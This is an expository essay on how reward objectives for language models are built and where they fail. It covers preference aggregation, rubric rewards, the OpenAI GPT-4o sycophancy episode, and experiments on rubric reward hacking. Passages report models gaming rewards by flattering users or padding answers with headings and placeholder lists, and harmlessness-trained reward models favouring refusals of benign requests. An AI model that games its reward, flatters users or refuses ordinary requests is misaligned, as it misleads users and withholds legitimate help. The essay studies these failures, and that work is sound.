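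Often everyone wants the chatbot to give only the majority's answer. If 40% of annotators pick an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, nobody wants the chatbot to give that dose 40% of the time. An election also gives the whole office to a candidate with 60% of the vote, but the losing voters know they lost and can try again in a few years. The woman sees one confident answer and can't tell that four in ten annotators would have told her the opposite.

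A single score can also hide a disagreement that has no majority winner. If a third answer, C, advises her to take her father along, three equal groups of annotators might rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which implies that people are evenly split on every pair. Großmann cites a more general result by Ge and colleagues, that standard ways of turning preferences into a reward can violate basic rules of consistent choice.

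### The same score for different answers

Rubric rewards put some of the priorities back in writing. Someone lists criteria for a good answer and gives each one points, and a language model acting as judge checks which criteria an answer meets. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give the usual formula:

reward = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₖGₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

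Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and G is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the woman's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes her career seriously | 4 | Yes | No |
| Takes her father's needs seriously | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a practical next step | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two answers give her opposite priorities and earn the same reward. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards for several answers to the same prompt, so it can't favor either answer here. The answer the model was already more likely to give stays more likely. Moving one point from the father to the career would change the rewards to 0.7 and 0.5, and training would then favor the first answer every time.

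The rubric has an advantage over the paired comparison. An answer that takes both the career and the father seriously earns at least 0.8, so training pushes the model toward it, whereas annotators who see only A and B cannot ask for such an answer. Anyone, including the woman's father, could also read the rubric and object to how it assigns points.

Yazdani and colleagues see the ties as lost information and propose a fix borrowed from educational testing. Their method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains an answer's pattern of passes and failures. In one comparison, the method separated 83% of the tied pairs of answers on medical questions and 39% on science questions. Averaged over four data sets, a small model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria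 than one trained on the weighted sum. Each condition had only one training run, so some of that difference could be luck.

The method assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality. That is reasonable for a chemistry explanation, where a correct equation and correct units are both signs that the writer understands the subject. But concern for the career and concern for the father aren't signs of the same quality. The method could still break the tie, but it would use statistics about which criteria models often fail to meet, and those are irrelevant to what a daughter owes her father.

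### The critique of "helpful, honest and harmless"

Many developers say they want their models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell and colleagues, who introduced these three terms, said they chose them "because they are simple and memorable", and warned that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that later work adopted the terms but neglected the warning. Companies now report gains in helpfulness and harmlessness without defining either.

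Their most specific objection concerns harmlessness. Annotators, or an AI system standing in for them, pick the less harmful of two answers, so the winner may still be harmful. If someone asks how to lose 15 kilograms in a month, and one answer recommends eating 500 calories a day while the other recommends consuming only water, the first will win. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so the comparison doesn't record that both are dangerous. Developers can reduce the problem by including a safe answer in some comparisons, but then somebody has to know what a safe answer would be.

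In one of its instructions, Anthropic asked which response a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that these virtues can conflict. A friend who says a business plan will fail may be wise but impolite. An answer's length and grammar can also distract annotators from its accuracy. The critics cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

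Honesty is similarly hard to reward. If a developer rewards a model for expressing uncertainty, the model may use phrases such as "I'm not sure" more often without those phrases matching its actual mistakes any more closely.

Helpfulness depends on whom the system is supposed to help, and people who speak less common languages often get less help from it. Helpfulness is also in tension with harmlessness. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), lists harmless requests that an overcautious system might evade, such as "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a program.

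The broadest objection is that annotators judge isolated texts, while many harms arise only when people and institutions use a system. An annotator would see no harm in a polite rejection letter, even if an employer sends ten thousand of them to qualified people. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that RLHF has improved language models, but argue that it is not sufficient for safety and should be one part of a design that also covers institutions and procedures. That conclusion is hard to dispute, though it gives developers little immediate help in writing guidelines.

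### Whether the ratings are preferences

The 60 votes for answer A could come from 60 annotators who firmly believe that the woman should go, while the other 40 firmly believe that she should stay. Or 20 might firmly believe that she should go, while the other 80 have no opinion and split evenly by chance. The fitted gap is 0.41 either way. In the first case, training hides a real disagreement. In the second, giving A 98% of the time is unfair to no one, because everyone with an opinion agrees.

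*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out what annotators' ratings reflect before combining them. It draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People also read the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive.

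To test this, they looked for pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a data set of rated conversations, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did.

They then examined 44 of the PRISM cases in which the prompt and the answer were identical. They classified 25 as ratings without a real opinion behind them. One person rated the same offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from a single person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

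These 44 cases came from pairs that differed by 15 points or more, so they describe inconsistent ratings but don't show how common they are. The greeting is also an easy example to criticize, because it has little to do with human values. The evidence from PluriHarms is more worrying. One annotator rated the harm of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 71% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30.

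In PluriHarms, such errors didn't cancel out over many ratings, though engineers usually expect them to. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Removing inconsistent annotators is also a decision about values, because it makes the standard stricter. Consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, since someone who rates every mention of drugs at 95 is consistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model. They don't want developers to abandon RLHF, but they ask for cheap checks, such as showing annotators a few items twice. Those checks would catch the person who gave "Hello" three different ratings, but not two people who consistently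 mean different things by "helpful".

### Helpfulness against harmlessness in one model

Even with sound ratings, a reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score. To measure the effect of combining them, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from six small language models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. A third of the reward models learned only from the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a third only from the harmlessness comparisons, and a third from both. The researchers then ran two tests of whether each reward model scored the better answer higher. Random guessing would get 50% on both.

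| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Trick pairs, where the worse answer looks helpful | 23% | 74% | 21% |

On questions that, like the Linux one, sound risky but deserve an answer, the models trained on harmlessness alone scored the proper answer above the refusal only 6% of the time. The models trained on helpfulness usually gave the trick answers the higher score. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deception. But the two kinds of model have nearly opposite results in the table, which suggests that both were partly scoring how helpful an answer looks, with helpfulness training rewarding that appearance and harmlessness training penalizing it.

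On both tests, the models trained on both aims did almost exactly as well as those trained on helpfulness alone. To measure what mixing loses, the researchers took the items that at least one of the two specialized models got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This share averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and fell to 0.24 on the trick pairs. The measure is harsh because when the two specialized models disagree on every pair, one of them must be right each time, which gives them a perfect combined score that no single model could be expected to match.

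Inside the models, nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness. These shared neurons made up less than 5% of the total but had a large effect on scores. Copying their activity into a mixed model moved its scores in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. So the two aims compete for the same parts of the network. Much larger models might have room to keep them apart, but the study didn't test this.

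The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in these mixed models resulted from the training data and the limits of the network, and nobody chose it. Locating it required an experiment on neurons.

### Putting the principles in writing

Developers can answer part of this criticism by publishing their aims. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI has a Model Spec for its own, and both have revised them. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a forum post, explains how such a text can become a training signal. Because language models can interpret text, a developer can use one to judge answers against the written principles, with its judgments serving as the reward. An early principle was to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible".

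Publishing a training policy lets critics quote it. In November 2025, Anthropic described its efforts to train Claude for "political even-handedness" (Fortune, 2025) while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". People who think some political views don't deserve equal treatment can now argue with that policy. If it were only implicit in a reward model fitted to unexplained choices, they would first have to prove that it existed.

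But a published principle still has to be applied. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that a substantial portion of preference data falls where the principles conflict or don't favor either answer. If one principle is to respect privacy and another is to protect people from harm, the two conflict when a mother asks how to read her teenage son's messages, and whoever labels the comparison has to decide which principle takes priority.

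*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who also apply general rules to cases that the rules don't settle. But judges give reasons, and higher courts can overrule them. The paper argues that annotators have too much discretion and too little scrutiny, and it proposes ways to use their choices to measure which principles they put first. It warns that without such measurements, published principles could become "alignment-washing", a false appearance of ethical compliance.

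Razeghi adds that a model's ranking of its principles shows up only in the answers it gives in use, so auditors who test a stored collection of answers can miss it. If evasive replies make up 1% of the collection but 30% of the model's replies to real users, an auditor who scores the collection will hardly notice them.

### Principles from a fair process

Publishing a principle doesn't give a company the right to choose it for everyone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that the principles in use often come from developers' private decisions, combined with sources such as human rights documents. It says that the principles should come from fair public deliberation.

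In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make this the basis of a general theory. They object that "helpful, honest and harmless" is incomplete because it gives too little guidance to a system that works in many fields and affects many parties. The woman with the job offer is the user, but the answer also affects her father. They also think it has the wrong kind of justification. People affected by a system are owed reasons they could accept despite their different beliefs about what is valuable, and a company finding three words memorable isn't such a reason. They propose aligning AI instead with the principles that a fair process would produce, which they expect to form a complete set that can vary with the context.

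The idea builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which argued that theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people would endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than for the true moral principles. Google DeepMind (2020), where Gabriel worked, summarized three ways to find such fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus among the world's moral traditions, perhaps in human rights. Another is the veil of ignorance, philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The third is social choice, which combines individual views by a method such as voting.

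Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose a principle that helps the worst-off, as Rawls's theory would predict, and more likely to stand by their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. Whoever decides whether to use a veil therefore has a good deal of influence over which principle people choose.

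### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) turns a fair process into a formula for political questions. It proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should win as much approval as possible from each side, with equal approval from both. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. He rejects an obvious alternative, training a chatbot never to change anyone's vote, because such a system would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

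Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state it formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is then:

the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

The frontier is there to rule out answers that everyone dislikes equally. A refusal that scores 0.30 with both sides is excluded because both prefer an answer that scores 0.68 and 0.66. The rule can be too strict. Between an answer that scores 0.60 with both sides and one that scores 0.90 and 0.59, it picks the first, giving up 0.30 of one side's approval to gain 0.01 of the other's.

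The researchers tested the idea on 20 American policy disputes, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and used models from five companies to generate 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and balanced answers with a paragraph for each side.

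| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Under the formula, the neutral answer was the balanced one on 60% of the issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is a real but modest achievement. A score of 0.50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means agreeing, so the typical participant was between indifference and approval.

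On average, people approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than one that argued their own side. Abortion was an exception, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Some participants rejected the premise of a balanced answer, including one who wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin."

This objective has a clear advantage over the Bradley–Terry reward in the woman's case. Suppose the 60 annotators who think she should go and the 40 who think she should stay approve of three answers as follows.

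| | The 60 | The 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Stay | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Sets out both considerations | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In paired comparisons, "go" beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, so training would converge on it. Maximum equal approval picks the third answer, which gives the person who asked the minority's reasons. This formula accounts for the disagreement because it was designed with the two sides built in.

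### Who defines the process

Großmann finds Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem "from finding the right values to defining a fair process". On the woman's question, for example, a majority vote favors "go", while maximum equal approval favors setting out both considerations. Behind a veil of ignorance, people who didn't know whether they would be the daughter or the father might give most weight to whoever stood to lose more, and tell her to stay. Each procedure has respectable defenders, and choosing a procedure comes close to choosing the advice.

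Maximum equal approval involves several such choices. Stray and colleagues divided people by one survey question per issue. On abortion, one side wanted it legal in all or most cases and the other wanted it illegal in all or most cases. Someone who cares mainly about how late in pregnancy it is allowed might draw the line elsewhere, and a different line could make a different answer neutral. The formula also counts the sides equally, whatever their size. If the split over the woman's job were 90 to 10, with the same approval scores, "go" would have an average approval of 0.76 across all 100 people and the balanced answer 0.65, yet the formula would still choose the balanced one. Stray and colleagues say the formula can be adapted to weight sides by size, but someone has to decide when to do that.

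They restrict the definition to policy disputes, defend it with political theory, and say that not every AI system should be neutral. They don't claim that the definition is free of values. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that true neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it.

Großmann's objection is correct, but something may still have been gained, because disputes about procedure can be narrower than the disputes they replace. People who will never agree about abortion mostly do agree that elections should decide who writes the law on it, and they can often say what would make an election unfair without knowing who will win. Whether the same holds for chatbots depends on who runs the procedure. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, separate the question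 of whether a moral judgment is justified from the question of whether anyone may legitimately impose it on people who reasonably disagree. An election's result can be legitimately imposed on the losers because they had a vote and can vote again, but the father has no vote in a survey of paid participants commissioned by the company that sells the chatbot.

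## What happens to the value when the number is maximized

Even if a fair process has settled what an objective should contain, training can still produce a model that raises its score in ways that nobody who wrote the objective wanted.

### Two failures that look alike

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law assumes that the measure once tracked something people wanted and still want. The formalism trap can also leave people complaining that the number isn't what they meant, but in that case they never agreed on what they meant.

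Suppose a cancer clinic trains a chatbot to advise patients about a further round of chemotherapy, and rewards each answer for the number of side effects it names. Before training, a typical answer names four, all real. After training, it names twelve, five of them false. Patients, doctors and engineers all agree the answers have become worse, and a better proxy fixes the problem. If the clinic counts real side effects minus false ones, the later answer scores 7 − 5 = 2 and the earlier one scores 4.

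The clinic also wants to reward good advice about whether to have the treatment. With chemotherapy, a patient can expect nine months of life, four of them comfortable. Without it she can expect six months, five of them comfortable. The clinic scores each choice by its comfortable months plus w times its uncomfortable months:

with treatment: 4 + 5w

without treatment: 5 + w

Treatment scores higher if w is above 0.25. Better medical records would make the forecasts more accurate, but they don't determine w, and reasonable people choose values on both sides of 0.25. The clinic could ask each patient for her own w, since she has to live through those months. An insurer can't do this when deciding whether to pay for everyone's treatment.

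A rough way to tell the failures apart is to show the trained model's answers to the people who asked for the objective. If they all dislike the answers, the proxy has failed and a better one may help. If some approve and others don't, they probably disagree about the value itself.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

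OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

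Invented scores show how training can reward flattery even when nobody has told the model to flatter and the main reward favors candor. A user tells the model he wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. On the main reward, a candid answer scores 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid answers and 85% of flattering ones. If the thumbs-up rate makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.68 to 0.65. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66.

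Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, the same signal that was causing the problem.

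OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that launching it was a mistake. By Sunday, April 27, the model's behavior was clearly a problem. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over such problems even when user metrics look good.

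This was mainly a case of Goodhart's law. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could judge the result by its own published standard, and its remedies were mostly better measurements. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The same post acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." For example, people disagree about how much encouragement a chatbot should give someone who has just left a marriage. Restoring the old model brought back the level of encouragement it gave, but did not show that this level was right.

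### Rubrics and a stronger judge

In 2026 several teams tested whether rubric rewards, which add up points for each written criterion an answer meets, are harder to exploit than a thumbs-up. They looked for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward while moving away from what the reward was supposed to measure. To detect it, they compared the judgments of the language model that scores answers during training with those of stronger models that take no part in the training.

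Skalse and colleagues published a formal definition of reward hacking in 2022. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that when developers train against a learned reward model for a long time, the reward keeps rising, but a better measure of quality peaks and then falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

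Strictness alone can't explain why the stronger judge's marks fell while the other judge's rose, because a strict judge would give lower marks throughout. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could also be wrong in ways that change as the model changes, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined which criteria a model exploits. They trained the same model with either a weak judge or a strong one, and checked the results against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the model had just started to earn credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

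| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three types of similar size:

- In 36% of cases the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them, such as a drug's dose without its main risk.
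- In 35% the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated.
- In 29% the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of undeserved credit. A patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it the points anyway. To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. Of the answers each judge had credited before the deletion, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% and the newer GPT-5.4-mini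 70%.

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

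The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on whether they were correct or left something out. Rubric writers, whether people or programs, can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

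All these experiments depend on a judge whose verdict can stand for real quality. That is reasonable in medicine and science, where a dose can be factually wrong. It would be much less reasonable for the woman deciding whether to leave her elderly father and take a job abroad. If a stronger judge's score fell during training, it might only mean that the model had come to favor taking the job while the judge favored staying with her father. Researchers would then mistake a disagreement about values for reward hacking.

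### What the mitigations achieved

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the answers being compared on a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns its points only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

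The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600, for the largest model.

| | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The gains were less consistent in smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria on medical questions did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further. If two criteria cover almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are absent 25% of the time when they are dropped independently, but 50% of the time when they are dropped together.

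Stopping early would have worked better than any of this. With the full rubric, the science score peaked at 67.5% around step 200, ten points above the late average with dropout. Developers normally have to pay for the stronger judge to find the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal, which compares how the model answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The two sets of answers become more alike while training is working. In the four main runs, the answers were most alike within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

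Fan and Yoon changed the scoring so that a judge rates whether an answer satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The answer's score on that criterion is the lowest of the three ratings. Their method also rewrites vague criteria, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Together with other changes, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed judge.

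A rewritten criterion has to keep the meaning of the original. This rule prevents the rubric from drifting toward whatever the model already does, which is what a developer would want from a remedy for Goodhart's law. But it also means the method can't show that the original requirement was a bad one.

### The specification trap

Some critics think that better rubrics and judges can only postpone the problem. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of values is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument combines three difficulties:

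- Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, in which case there are no correct weights for combining them.
- A widely used system changes the world for which its developers wrote down the values. A developer might define transparency as giving clear explanations, and then find that the model gives clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers.

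Each difficulty has a known workaround, but Spizzirri argues that the workarounds undermine one another. Collecting more data on people's choices also captures more of their conflicts. Keeping several objectives separate postpones the choice of weights only until the system must pick an action. Retraining every few months replaces one fixed target with another. In this account, a specification becomes a trap when it is no longer updated in response to the process it governs.

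The point about weights is sound, and the clinic's w is an example. But Spizzirri also treats reward hacking as part of the trap and denies that it is a bug in the reward model. The rubric experiments suggest that a lot of it is a bug. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed most of the undeserved credit, although the rubric was still fixed. Training on a fixed rubric also improved the medical answers for about 240 steps before making them worse. How badly a closed objective fails therefore depends on how accurately the developer measures it and how long training continues.

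The paper's conclusions are narrower than its title suggests. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, and doesn't claim to have proved that every closed approach must fail. Spizzirri proposes a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build one.

The GPT-4o case is a warning for that project, because the thumbs-up signal made training more responsive to users and the model became worse. Spizzirri could reply that OpenAI was only updating a target that stayed fixed between updates. But a system that learns its values from the people it talks to could also win their approval by flattering them.

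### Whether conflicting measures restrain each other

One defense of formal objectives is that the danger lies in maximizing only one. Dai and Xiao, who argue for keeping conflicting fairness measures, also expect such measures to limit the damage from Goodhart's law. They cite a study in which researchers added a privacy limit that kept a medical imaging model from memorizing individual patients. The model's performance fell by 2% on the hospital data used to develop it but rose by 5% at an outside hospital.

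Neither that study nor the rest of their evidence is about reward hacking. The newer experiments partly support them, since spreading the pressure over many criteria seems to help. Yang and colleagues tried a method that concentrates the reward on whichever criteria best separate a model's answers, and it scored 27.0% with the stronger judge, against 28.2% when the rubric was left unchanged.

But having several measures isn't enough if the ones that restrain the model carry little weight. GPT-4o already had several reward signals when OpenAI added another, which weakened the restraint. The medical and science rubrics gave about 9% of the weight to criteria against errors and padding. The clinic also can't work out what w should be from conflicting measures.

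### When people adopt the number as their goal

In the cases so far, someone could still object that the score no longer matched the value. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how people can lose the standard they would need to make that objection. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, or still forming, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning. His opening example is a couple on a European holiday who wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it would earn them too few steps on their Fitbits.

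People can use a proxy without being captured by it if they stay in charge of it. Someone may count steps to feel healthier, ask herself after a few months whether she does, and throw the counter away if she doesn't. Nguyen distinguishes this from application capture, in which people describe their values as they always did but use the metric to decide each case. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge every article she writes by its citations. A company could do the same with helpfulness. OpenAI came close when it followed user metrics despite its testers' unease, though it reversed the decision within days.

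Nguyen thinks better metrics wouldn't fix this, because institutions need numbers that people can collect and compare without local knowledge. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was larger in poor country than in a fertile valley, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. A distant official can administer acres, but the same number of acres may support one family and not another. Nguyen accepts that a shared number is sometimes worth this loss, as with vaccination rates. He objects to people adopting such numbers as their values when they could have worked out values of their own that suited them better.

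His main evidence comes from field studies. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools. Applicants had previously weighed schools with quite different missions, including corporate law and service to poor communities. Afterward, most seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would take them. Employers read the rankings too, so some applicants had a practical reason to care. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied the Human Development Index, which the United Nations published with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to climb the ranking, even though a higher place brought no concrete reward.

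Accounting researchers have run experiments on a similar effect called surrogation, in which people act as though a measure were the goal it stands for. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that managers did this more when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. According to *Surrogation*, a seminar abstract, the presence of a measure is enough to cause the effect, even when pay doesn't depend on it. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016) reports six related experiments in which people who measured an activity such as walking or reading did more of it but sometimes enjoyed it less.

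The laboratory evidence shows only that people act on a measure during a task. The more serious part of Nguyen's claim, that their values change for years afterward, still rests on the field studies and his own observation.

The experiments also suggest ways to reduce surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers were less prone to it when they had helped choose the strategy. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a flexible measurement system also helped when business conditions were changing and an investment meant giving up other opportunities.

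Capture can keep a team training a chatbot from noticing the effects of Goodhart's law. Engineers who had come to think of the rubric score as quality would have seen the medical model's 72% only as progress. A simple precaution is to have people who don't know the rubric or the scores regularly compare new answers with old ones, and to let their verdict delay a release.

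## Reusing an objective in another setting

A team whose objective has worked in one place will usually want to use it in others. Reuse saves money, and according to Selbst and colleagues, computer science culture also treats code that works in many settings as more skillful and elegant than code written for one. With a social objective, this preference leads to the portability trap, which is reusing a solution where its assumptions fail.

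### Fair wrappers

Machine learning makes reuse easy because programmers sort problems by the kind of prediction they need. Whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no questions, so one program can handle all three. Fairness researchers kept this approach. In 2018, Alekh Agarwal and others published a method that Selbst and colleagues describe as a "fair wrapper", because it fits around any classifier. The user supplies the classifier's training program, data and a fairness formula, but doesn't need to specify what the data describe. The method trains the classifier repeatedly, reweighting the data each time to shrink the gap between groups, then combines the results.

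Anyone who uses the wrapper assumes that the labels are right, that future cases will resemble past ones, and that the formula suits the decision. The last assumption can fail without the software showing it. A court might equalize false positive rates because a false positive means jailing someone who would have appeared in court. If a company uses the same wrapper to screen résumés, "positive" might mean an invitation to an interview. A false positive then wastes an hour of the employer's time, while a false negative ends a good candidate's application, so the wrapper would equalize rates of the less harmful error.

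Selbst and colleagues point out that even two court districts, which are more alike than courts and hiring, can have different enough concerns about fairness that a tool made for one won't suit the other. They also warn that labeling code "fair" encourages people to borrow it without checking for such differences.

### Two assumptions about the same data

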